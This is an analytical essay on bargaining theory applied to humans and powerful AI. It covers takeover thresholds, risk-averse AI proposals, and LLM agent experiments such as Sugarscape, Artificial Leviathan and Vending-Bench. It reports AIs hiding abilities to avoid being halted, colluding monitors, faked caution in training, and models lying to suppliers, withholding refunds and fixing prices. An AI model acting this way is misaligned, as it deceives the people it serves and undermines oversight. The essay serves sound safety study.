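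Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition for such failures. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, what the AI can expect from war rises from 20 to 70, or 63 in today's terms. That is a shift of 43, while peace saves only 20. If the AI's chance of winning rose from 30 to just 40 percent, the shift would be 7, which leaves room for a deal the AI would honour. The two sides might still fail to find it, especially if the AI insisted on keeping everything that peace saves. A gradual rise in the AI's power is therefore less dangerous than a sudden one, even if the AI ends up equally powerful.

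Some bargains would shift power themselves, such as one over a strategic hill. According to Powell, Fearon later found that two states in his model never fight over territory if each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. Instead, the stronger state makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the weaker one to prefer it to war, so the weaker state loses territory without a fight. Fighting can break out if a single concession changes the odds abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might.

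In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He expects their power to shift unusually fast, because developers keep adding data and computing, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve themselves. He also thinks two of the most likely disputes would be about power itself. People will want to be able to switch AI systems off, and the systems may want the freedom to improve themselves. He sees no obvious compromise in either dispute, since even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power. Fearon's result suggests that small improvements might be easier to bargain over than an off-switch, which either works or doesn't.

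Goldstein also worries that people and AI systems may disagree about who would win a war, because AI abilities are hard to measure and the two have never fought. If a war would destroy 20 of the 100 at stake and each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 56 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much. He thinks such a war would also be hard to limit. States spare each other's civilians partly because both have civilians to lose, but AI systems may have none, and their data centres may be in human cities.

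He doesn't extend the argument to systems far stronger than people, because the stronger side's losses from a conflict shrink as the gap grows. Such systems would have little reason to bargain. The commitment problem is therefore a danger of the transition, when both sides can still do each other serious harm.

People might avoid a war by halting the development of more capable AI. In Mohseni's two-period version of the model, they halt if they expect the next agreement to be worse than the present one. The halt is wasteful when both sides could gain from continuing. In one numerical example, the AI's capability would rise from 2 to 100. When α, which measures how much the AI cares about people, is 0, people halt wastefully in 65 percent of the cases he considers, which differ in how independent and how strong a bargainer the AI would become. When α is 0.8, they do so in 86 percent, because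 a fairly caring AI already treats people well and they have more to lose. Once α is above about 0.995, they never halt wastefully. A binding promise from the AI would also solve the problem, but the AI may later outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni recommends securing such commitments while people can still halt development.

To halt at the right time, people also need to know how capable the AI is. Goldstein recommends better measurement, but an AI that expects people to halt it has a reason to do badly on tests. Suppose permission to continue is worth 10 to it and testers catch 60 percent of attempts to hide an ability. Hiding then gains it 4 on average, so it hides the ability if it loses less than 4 by doing so. Mohseni points out that an AI that cares about people may do the same, because it also values being allowed to continue. Catching an AI hiding an ability would therefore be poor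 evidence that it was misaligned. The result assumes that people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, and that such systems are rare enough for people to keep running those that seem weak. The incentive to hide might be weaker if people also considered an AI's alignment when deciding whether to halt it.

### Which AI systems spread

So far we have assumed a single AI with fixed goals. In practice, companies run many systems, copy the successful ones and retire others. An AI that leaves resources to people has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. If systems grow in proportion to what they keep, those that leave less to people will spread unless something limits them.

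Mohseni works out how strong the penalty must be. Suppose aligned systems leave people a quarter of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned system 40 percent of the time and take half of what it has, it loses 20 percent on average. That is less than the 25 percent that aligned systems give away, so misaligned systems spread. If monitors catch them 80 percent of the time, misaligned systems lose 40 percent on average and die out.

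The outcome is less stable if the monitors are AI systems from the same population and the misaligned ones don't report each other. The misaligned systems then take over if they make up more than 37.5 percent of the population. At 30 percent, the average loss falls from 40 to 28 percent, which is still enough to stop them. At 50 percent, it falls to 20 percent and they take over.

AIs that all care somewhat about people may still fail to keep them well off. Each would like people to be well off but would prefer another AI to provide the resources, so the AIs that care most give first and grow more slowly. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares less than the required amount, the human share eventually falls to the needed share or below.

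These results assume that growth depends on keeping resources. Developers and customers could favour systems that treat people well, much as breeders favour gentle animals. Mohseni counts this as a penalty on systems that don't, so the calculation already includes it. The penalty's strength depends on whether developers can tell which systems treat people well and whether they still control the copying of systems.

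### Who keeps leverage

An AI may depend heavily on human work without any particular group of people benefiting. Suppose it needs a mineral, worth 100 to it, that either of two towns can supply. Each town had an income of 60 before AI and would now have 30 without a deal. If one town asks for a deal that would leave it with 50, the other will accept 49, and they undercut each other until the winner ends up with barely more than 30. A sole supplier could ask for much more, and so could the two towns if they bargained together.

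Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. Chips and data centres are obvious examples, and some proposals for governing AI rely on controlling them. In an example from Mohseni, 5 percent of people control the supply of computing. They stay above their baseline with no alignment from the AI until its independence (θ) reaches about 0.92, while everyone else already needs an alignment (α) of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. Most of this gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a failed bargain. If the majority had the small group's values for both, it would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. Even so, the people who control computing might use their leverage only for themselves, and the rest would then depend on their goodwill.

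### Mitochondria and domestic animals

Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted a long time, and they seem to be hopeful counterexamples. Mitochondria, which provide energy inside animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria. People have kept cattle and dogs for thousands of years.

Mohseni replies that such relationships last for one of two reasons. Sometimes the stronger partner still needs the weaker one. Once that need ends, the weaker one can be lost, as when the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. In other cases, the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes moved into the host cell's nucleus, which put the host in control, and farmers decide which animals breed. People controlled this way by an AI might survive in large numbers,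 but on the AI's terms. The examples therefore show that a weaker partner can last, but they give much less reason to think it can stay independent.

### If people are cheap to keep, or the AI leaves them alone

AI might make the economy so large that people need only a tiny part of it. Mohseni agrees that an AI could then meet their needs with a small share of its resources. An AI that doesn't care about people would still have no reason to do so, as with the sunlight in Yudkowsky's essay, but one that cares a little could meet more of their needs. How much more depends on whether those needs can keep shrinking. Technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs, but probably only up to a point.

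An AI that needs nothing from people might also leave them alone. If people would lose nothing when bargaining failed, they would keep their baseline however weak they were. Mohseni accepts this. He argues that exchange stops supporting people once the AI neither needs nor fears them, but that they become worse off only if the AI also wants what they have. It could get this without attacking them, for example by outbidding them for land, as the robots' owners do in the farming example.

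Mohseni adds that being left with enough to live on may not satisfy people who also want to be able to correct the AI. The AI loses some output whenever people correct it, and the more effective their oversight is, the more the AI has to care about them to accept it. This conflict remains even if the AI has a modest goal.

Law might protect people after they have lost their leverage, as Hanson hopes. Mohseni answers that something would have to enforce it, either another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about people, or a constraint built into the AI, which would be a form of alignment. However, AIs that didn't care about people might still enforce a shared law to protect themselves from one another. The loss to an AI that robbed people could then grow as fast as its output, so *c* could stay above 0.25 at any level of capability. Mohseni's model doesn't rule this out,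 because he assumes that *c* shrinks as capability grows instead of deriving this from how AIs would treat one another.

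## How the agent's goal changes the choice

Laws and threats of retaliation protect people by making seizure risky. How far the risk deters an agent depends on what it wants. Suppose an AI can accept a deal that gives it a quarter of all resources for certain, or try to seize everything. Seizure succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it scores nothing as 0, it seizes when

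*q* > (score from a quarter) / (score from everything).

The table keeps these options fixed and changes only how the AI scores a share *x* of all resources.

| Score | Score from a quarter | Score from everything | The AI seizes if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*² | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| *x* | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| √*x* | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4*x* up to a quarter, then always 1 | 1 | 1 | never |

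In the first row, each extra unit of resources is worth more to the AI than the last, as it might be if its project works only on a huge scale. In the second row, the AI is a linear maximiser, which values every unit equally. In the third, each extra unit is worth less than the last, so the AI is risk-averse and prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. Even an AI that values every paperclip equally will be risk-averse about resources if it uses the best ore first and gets fewer paperclips from each further tonne. In the last row, a quarter of all resources meets the AI's goal completely.

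When *q* is 1, the AIs in the first three rows all seize, because they risk nothing and value having everything more than having a quarter. Any agent that always wants more, even if only slightly, would do the same. The next table shows how large a share a deal would have to offer to be worth as much as the attempt to seize everything.

| Chance that seizure succeeds | Share a linear maximiser needs | Share an AI with the score √*x* needs |
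|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Diminishing returns make an agent favour exchange over seizure only when seizure is risky. If returns diminish gently, as with √*x*, they have little effect once the risk is small.

### Paying a cautious AI

A sharper curve would do much more. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems to score their wealth *w*, in dollars, roughly as

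1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

An AI with this goal gives $100 a score of 0.63 and $1,000 a score of 0.99995, and no amount of money scores above 1. Companies would pay the AI for its work and, after some vetting, let it spend the money as it liked.

Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the world and a 51 percent chance of receiving what people promise it. If a successful takeover has a value of 1, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The AI values $394 at slightly more than 0.98, so a promise of that sum is worth just over 0.5, and the AI cooperates. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $394 is equivalent to a permanent income of about 10 cents a day. A linear maximiser with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. It might not believe such an offer, and if it did receive that much, it might be able to seize the rest.

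If *t* is the probability that people pay, the AI needs a payment of at least −100 × ln(1 − *q*/*t*) dollars.

| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | $71 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
| 98% | 99% | $460 |
| 99% | 98% | no sum is enough |

Payment works, then, only if the AI trusts people more than its own plan. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that an extremely powerful system might be too sure of success for payment to work. Its proposal is meant for earlier systems, which might suspect that an apparent opportunity was a test, and which could help people align their successors.

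The curve is also useful because the AI's wealth doesn't affect its caution. An AI with the score √*x* and no money prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, but once it owns $1,000 it prefers the gamble. An AI with the recommended score takes the $40 in both cases.

More caution isn't always better, because extreme risk aversion discourages bold seizures but encourages safe, petty theft. An AI a hundred times as cautious would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that an extremely risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of a worse fate.

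Companies can afford to train AI only on small gambles, so the caution has to carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model trained to choose cautiously when little is at stake. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. The result is encouraging, but nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real chance to seize power, and an AI that already had large ambitions could fake caution during training.

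One reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* thought its proposal was probably good if it could be made to work, but with "some big discounts". One of the proposal's claimed benefits is that cautious AIs could be paid to admit to bad goals. The reader doubted that such admissions would move researchers and governments as much as catching an AI attempting a takeover.

### When the total is about to grow

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk that the prospect of enormous growth should make rivals more willing to share. When the total is about to multiply, securing a good share matters more than fighting for a bigger one.

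Suppose the world has 100 units of resources today and will soon have 100,000. An AI that leaves people 0.1 percent of the future total leaves them as much as the whole world has now. A linear maximiser gives up only 0.1 percent of its score by doing this, so it will share if a fight carries more than a 0.1 percent risk of losing everything. Without growth, leaving people 100 units would leave the AI with nothing.

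This works because people ask for so little. If they insist on half, a linear maximiser fights whenever its chance of winning is above 50 percent, however much the total grows. For an AI with the score √*x*, the threshold likewise stays at 71 percent. Growth raises the threshold only for agents whose scores level off faster than √*x*. With a score of log(1 + *x*), where *x* is now the number of units, it rises from 85 percent to 94 percent.

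If an AI always wants more and is certain to win a war without losing anything, growth doesn't protect people from it, because even 0.1 percent more is worth having. The damage a war would do can still protect them. If a war would set growth back so far that the winner ended up with 40,000 units, the AI would do better to stay at peace and have half of 100,000, even if it were certain to win.

### Goals that can be fully met

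An agent that wants only a limited amount seems much safer. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* treats goals that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future as exceptions to instrumental convergence.

The usual objection is that such an agent can always use more resources to make success more certain. Suppose an AI wants one observatory to keep running for a thousand years, and a quarter of all resources is enough to build and run it. Under the deal, the observatory has a 98 percent chance of lasting, because people might break their word or a rival might attack. If the AI owned everything, it could add defences and spare observatories and raise the chance to 99.9 percent. It therefore seizes if

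*q* × 0.999 > 0.98,

or when *q* is above about 98.1 percent. That is far more restrained than the linear maximiser, which seizes above 25 percent. But if seizure is certain to succeed, the AI still takes everything, just to add 1.9 percentage points to the observatory's chances.

The objection therefore holds only if owning everything is safer than the deal. If people helped guard the observatory and raised its chance of surviving to 99.95 percent, the AI would have no reason to seize anything, however powerful it became. A goal that ended tomorrow would be even easier to protect, because less could go wrong.

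Some unintended goals may take very little to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from March 2026, discusses AI systems that want high marks from whatever grades their work. Developers could give such a system high marks as long as they didn't catch it misbehaving. The essay compares this desire to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person, although almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat.

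Developers would look for a payment that the AI liked about as much as a 99 percent chance of the best cheap outcome they could offer. If the AI was 95 percent sure that the developers would keep paying, it would try to seize control only if it thought its chance of success was above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 percent.

The danger is that the AI also has a hidden ambition. Suppose marks make up 90 percent of its score and control of the world makes up the other 10 percent. If it gets half the marks it wants, it seizes control when its chance of success is above 45 percent. If it gets all of them, the threshold rises to 90 percent, and more marks can't raise it further. Redwood Research also warns that once the AI has its marks, it might put all its effort into the ambition, much as well-fed opponents of a government have more time to organise a rebellion.

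Finding out what an AI wants may be harder than providing it. In the essay's test of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. The denial could be true, or the model could have judged that admitting to preferences would look bad.

### An AI that wants little and needs nobody

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion below it, Barnett (2024) argues that as AI takes over the economy, people will become easier to harm, but there will also be less to gain from harming them. Hunter-gatherers today almost never get in the way of anyone's plans, but if they controlled the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them would have a reason to fight them.

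People also harm wild animals unintentionally, by clearing forests and putting up buildings, and AI might harm people the same way. Barnett doubts it, because people, unlike animals, can negotiate and keep agreements, and might use technology to enhance their abilities. He adds that AIs might adopt a norm against harming weaker agents, since each could become weaker than its successors.

His argument is most convincing for an AI with modest wants. An AI that always wants more has a use for the hunter-gatherers' land even if they never trouble it. But a modest AI may still see people as a danger. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people would be much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. People would then be one reason why the chance for the AI with the observatory was only 98 percent under the deal. If people could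 reliably show that they weren't building a rival, the AI would lose this motive for killing them.

In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that an AI might be able to double its expected wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, even after allowing for a 40 percent chance of being caught. Barnett generally answers such cases by arguing that conflict wastes resources, so both sides should prefer to negotiate. Byrnes replied that negotiation here would mean paying the AI not to release the disease, which is extortion, and that another AI could make the same demand five minutes later. Barnett thought people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, because it would create so much wealth, but he acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this.

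Mohseni agrees with Barnett about people who care only about consumption. For people who also want the power to correct the AI, his model gives the α, or concern for human welfare, that the AI would need. Let *c* be the weight they put on this power, ρ the chance that they use it, and *g* the value of the AI's goal to itself, which is at most 1. Giving people a little more control costs the AI (1 − α)ρ*g* per unit and gains it α*c*. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it accepts correction only if

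α ≥ ρ*g* / (ρ*g* + *c*).

With *c* at 0.5 and *g* at 1, the AI needs an α of 0.17 if people correct it 10 percent of the time, and 0.64 if they correct it 90 percent of the time. The required α in this example never exceeds 0.67, however capable the AI becomes, but for an insatiable goal it approaches 1.

Mohseni assumes that no gain in consumption can make up for losing all control. Barnett writes that a comfortable retirement would be enough to make AI agents worthwhile for him. So their disagreement is partly about what people want, as well as about what AI will do.

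### Agents that bind themselves

So far, the agent has kept a deal only when it gained more by keeping the deal than by breaking it. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that an agent can do better as a "constrained maximiser" than as a straightforward maximiser, which cheats whenever it would gain by cheating. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with others it expects to keep them, even when it could gain by cheating.

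Suppose two traders can each deliver their goods or cheat, in a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Salib and Goldstein's model. If both deliver, each gains 6. If both cheat, each gains 3. If only one cheats, he gains 9 and the other gets nothing. Two straightforward maximisers cheat each other and get 3 each, while two constrained maximisers who recognise each other both deliver and get 6 each.

The argument depends on how well agents can read one another. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, *f* the chance that a cheat fools one of them, and *r* the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When they don't recognise a partner as one of their own, they cheat too. Gauthier's reasoning then implies that they do better on average than straightforward maximisers if

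*p*/*f* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers, who cheat, only if they recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. Suppose they recognise each other with probability *p* = 0.8 and cheats fool them with probability *f* = 0.2. Constrained maximisers then average 3.9 and straightforward ones 3.6. If *f* rises to 0.3, constrained maximisers average 3.75 and straightforward ones 3.9.

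Byrnes and Barnett disagree about what *r* would be among AIs. Byrnes thinks most people never seriously consider theft, because they have an innate desire for the approval of those they respect. He estimates that about 1 percent of people have no such attachment to norms, and warns against expecting the same institutions to work in a population where over 99 percent have none. *p* has to be about twice *f* if 99 percent are constrained, and 101 times *f* if only 1 percent are. Barnett thinks social norms mostly come from experience of what works, so rational AIs in similar situations would adopt similar ones.

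Gauthier also restricted which agreements a constrained maximiser should keep. His proviso forbids an agent from improving its own position through dealings that leave someone else worse off than they would have been with no interaction. The farmer and his armed neighbour would therefore have to bargain from the farmer's original 10, not from the 2 that a raid would leave him.

An agent that needs willing partners does better to offer them fair terms, even if it has no sympathy for them. People who accept bad terms under threat have no reason to keep them once the threat is gone, and anyone known to accept such terms invites more threats.

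That reason disappears if the stronger party doesn't need willing partners. Even a constrained maximiser cooperates only if it expects to do at least as well as it would if nobody cooperated. An AI that is sure to win a fight would get everything without cooperation, so it would refuse a deal for a quarter. Gauthier accepted this implication, writing that people benefit from horses without cooperating with them, and that when one party gains most by coercing another, his theory gives it no reason to stop. Other strong agents would have to enforce his proviso for it to protect the weak, as they would with Hanson's shared law.

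### Whether taking is the only stable outcome

A deal is stable if neither side would gain by breaking it. The AI with the observatory will keep a deal that protects its goal at least as well as seizure would, even if nobody could stop it from taking everything. So extraction isn't the only stable outcome for a very capable agent. But for an AI that always wants more and doesn't care about people, a deal is stable only while seizure might fail, would destroy too much or would lead to later losses.

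The agent's goal also has to last. Some philosophers argue that a cautious agent that expects to face the same favourable gamble many times should accept it every time, because the gains will probably outweigh the losses. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that this argument fails for an AI with the recommended score. If such an AI would refuse each of a set of independent gambles, it would also refuse the whole set, so expecting many gambles gives it no reason to become less cautious.

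Competition from bolder AIs is a bigger threat. Suppose 100 cautious AIs and 100 bold ones start with 1 unit each. The cautious ones keep what they have. The bold ones stake everything ten times in a row, each time with a 90 percent chance of doubling it. About 65 of them lose everything, but the other 35 have 1,024 units each, or almost 36,000 in total, compared with 100 for the cautious AIs. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, one safety advantage of cautious systems is that they would avoid risky investments and so would struggle to grow rich enough to take over gradually. But the same caution would leave them unable to restrain bold rivals that had already won several times, so people would have to stop those rivals early, while their gambles could still fail.

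## What AI agents do when they can both earn and take

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers have put language models in situations where they can produce things, trade them or take them from others. A researcher describes the situation in a prompt, the model replies with an action, and a program works out the result and describes the new situation. Some prompts set no goal, while others include an instruction to make as much money as possible.

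### Two starving agents

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents search a grid for food. Every agent uses energy at each step and dies when it runs out. It can collect energy, reproduce, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these options but set no goal.

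In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and the grid held no food. An agent that stays still uses 1 unit a step, so two peaceful agents could each last about 20 steps. If one killed the other and got all its energy, it could last about 40. The total is about 40 steps of life either way. The agents had nothing to produce and nothing worth trading, so one could gain only at the other's expense.

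GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test after adding one sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with the game sentence | Shared | Shared, with the game sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
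| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, and the standard deviations also fit six trials for each model and prompt. With six trials, GPT-4o would have attacked in five without the extra sentence and in one with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

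Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because the model attacked less often when the prompt called the situation a game. But the energy, the options and the danger of death were the same in both versions. The result fits equally well with a model that continues a survival story differently from a game. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

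Scarcity also affected behaviour. In a world with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so these percentages are poor evidence about current systems, but the test does show that models with the same options and the same prompt can act in opposite ways.

### From robbery to a single ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, simulated a society of nine agents using GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away.

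Farming 10 units of land produced a random amount of food between 0 and 10 units. The average was 5 units, five times what an agent ate, so an agent could usually live well without robbing anyone. It had less reason to trade, because all the agents, like Oppenheimer's peasants, started with the same goods and farmed equally well.

The victim of a robbery could fight back or give in. A victim that gave in permanently became the robber's subordinate. The robber could then take whatever it liked from the victim, and in return was supposed to protect it from other robbers. If a superior later gave in to another agent, its subordinates also came under the new superior.

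In each of four runs with the standard settings, everyone ended up under one ruler. Dai and colleagues compare this with Thomas Hobbes's theory that people would escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. The table gives averages from 85 runs, including many with altered settings.

| Share of all actions | Before there was a single ruler | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
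| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trades that both sides accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Much of this behaviour was written into the prompts, which described each agent as self-centred and free of ethical restraint. The prompts also included the statements that robbery could raise an agent's social position while farming could not, and that an agent with less than 1 unit of food would rob next. The early violence is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do without such instructions.

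The prompts also advised victims to resist a robber until they had lost to it many times, and then submit. No agent could take back a submission, so the number of independent groups could only fall from the initial nine. Subordinates weren't allowed to resist their superior, which explains some of the fall in resisted robberies. The prompts are unclear about whether subordinates could rob one another, so the rules may also explain part of the fall in robbery.

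When agents could remember only the previous day, a ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge, compared with 21 days in a run with the standard settings. The delay makes sense if an agent has to remember its defeats before it gives in, as the prompt told it to.

Peace under the ruler also didn't necessarily make everyone prosperous. Agents offered more trades, but others still accepted only about a third of them. The study counts actions, not how much food each agent kept, so the ruler, like Olson's stationary bandit, could have taken a large share of the harvest in a few robberies that nobody was allowed to resist.

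### One agent that argues for cooperation

Other agents, as well as prompts, can influence how an agent behaves. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Red-Black Game, in which each of two five-member teams chooses to cooperate or defect. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3. If both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Mutual cooperation is therefore positive-sum, one-sided defection is zero-sum and mutual defection is negative-sum.

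The teams play ten rounds, three of them for higher stakes. Before each round, each team's members speak in turn and then vote. When all five members were ordinary copies of Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download, the team cooperated in 24.8 percent of rounds.

The researchers then made a "seed" agent by training another copy of the model on discussions in which a larger model, Kimi K2, had argued for cooperation. A team of one seed and four ordinary copies cooperated in 62.2 percent of rounds, in scenarios that the training had not included. A team of five seeds cooperated in 95.6 percent.

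A single seed's effect seems to come mostly from its arguments. When the seed could only state its choice and vote, the team cooperated in 38 percent of rounds. Hsing and colleagues also tested copies trained on general reasoning problems with no cooperative content. One such copy still raised cooperation to 41 percent, but adding more brought it back to about 30 percent. Changing one member of a team may therefore have some effect by itself, but only the effect of seeds trained to argue for cooperation grew with their number.

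The same method can make agents less cooperative. The researchers trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had cooperated in 62 percent of rounds. With the new seed, cooperation fell to 13 percent.

The paper also reports a test in a different version of Sugarscape, where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Half of them use more sugar and half use more spice, so they can gain by trading. But after two agents agree on a trade, either can take the other's goods and hand over nothing.

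The researchers compared a population of only trained agents with a population of only ordinary ones. They gave all the agents the same prompt to pursue their own interests and exploit others.

| | Every agent trained | No agent trained |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Agents that avoided starvation | 85% | 13% |
| Average wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |

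The trained agents died about three times as rich as the ordinary ones, although the prompt told both groups to be selfish. Because every agent needed a trading partner, exploitation destroyed most of the gains the exploiters could have made.

Despite these figures, one good agent may not be enough to reform a large population. When Hsing and colleagues mixed trained agents with neutrally prompted ones in Sugarscape, trade between the untrained agents hardly changed until half the population was trained. Even then, the share of their encounters that ended in a trade rose only from 34.8 to 38.2 percent over the whole run. The improvement came late, and between steps 61 and 80 the share was 55.3 percent, compared with 17.9 percent in a population with no trained agents. A seed in the Red-Black Game can persuade its whole team at once, but agents in Sugarscape meet in pairs, and many had become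 distrustful before they met enough honest partners.

### A year of running a vending machine

Unlike these simulations, Vending-Bench gives agents one simple quantity to maximise. In this benchmark from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are hostile. TechFeed reports that it starts with $500 and that only its final bank balance counts. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the instruction, which begins "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance".

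The test comes in two versions. In Vending-Bench 2, a single agent deals with simulated customers and suppliers. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines in the same place and can email one another, trade and send money. Agents in the Arena share customers, so their balances aren't comparable with those in the single-agent version.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a single-agent record in February 2026 with an average of $8,017.59. Google's Gemini 3 held the previous record of $5,478.16. Some of Claude's methods were dishonest. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a customer who bought an expired Snickers bar. The model agreed to a refund and then didn't pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". It also made up quotes when bargaining with a supplier, according to Inc.

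In the Arena, Opus 4.6 proposed that its rivals all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Futurism also reports that it sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock. When an OpenAI model's machine ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75 percent.

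Its successor, Opus 4.7, and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and found no other deceptive or power-seeking conduct of the kind seen in the earlier models, but Opus 4.8 also made much less money.

This is weak evidence that dishonesty pays, because Opus 4.8 also made mistakes that had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept its Coke well above its competitors' price even after customers stopped buying. Opus 4.7 also got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, but that result is harder to interpret because some of the difference may have come from lies.

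GPT-5.5 is better evidence that an agent can win without such tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that it beat Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. That description comes from Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, makes GPT-5.5, but he was citing Andon Labs' results, and a later round supported the same conclusion.

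That later round included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports five Arena runs in which Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock in order to control the competitor's prices. It still finished behind both other models in the Arena, and it earned less than Opus 4.7 in the single-agent version.

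In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form one, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs found that this explained only part of the difference, because the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

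### The match in July 2026

In July 2026, Opus 5 raised the single-agent record to an average of $11,181.87 over five runs. In that month's Arena round, according to TechFeed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished ahead of Opus 5, with about $7,400 to its $7,000. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished with about $3,200.

Some press reports combined the two results. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the three-way contest and then gives Opus 5 the highest balance, at $11,182. Opus 5 earned that balance in the version with no rivals, but readers could easily conclude from the article that it made the money by cheating competitors. Lies to suppliers and unpaid refunds might still have contributed to the balance.

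The Arena match involved a cartel. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that all three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol lowered its price to $2.14.

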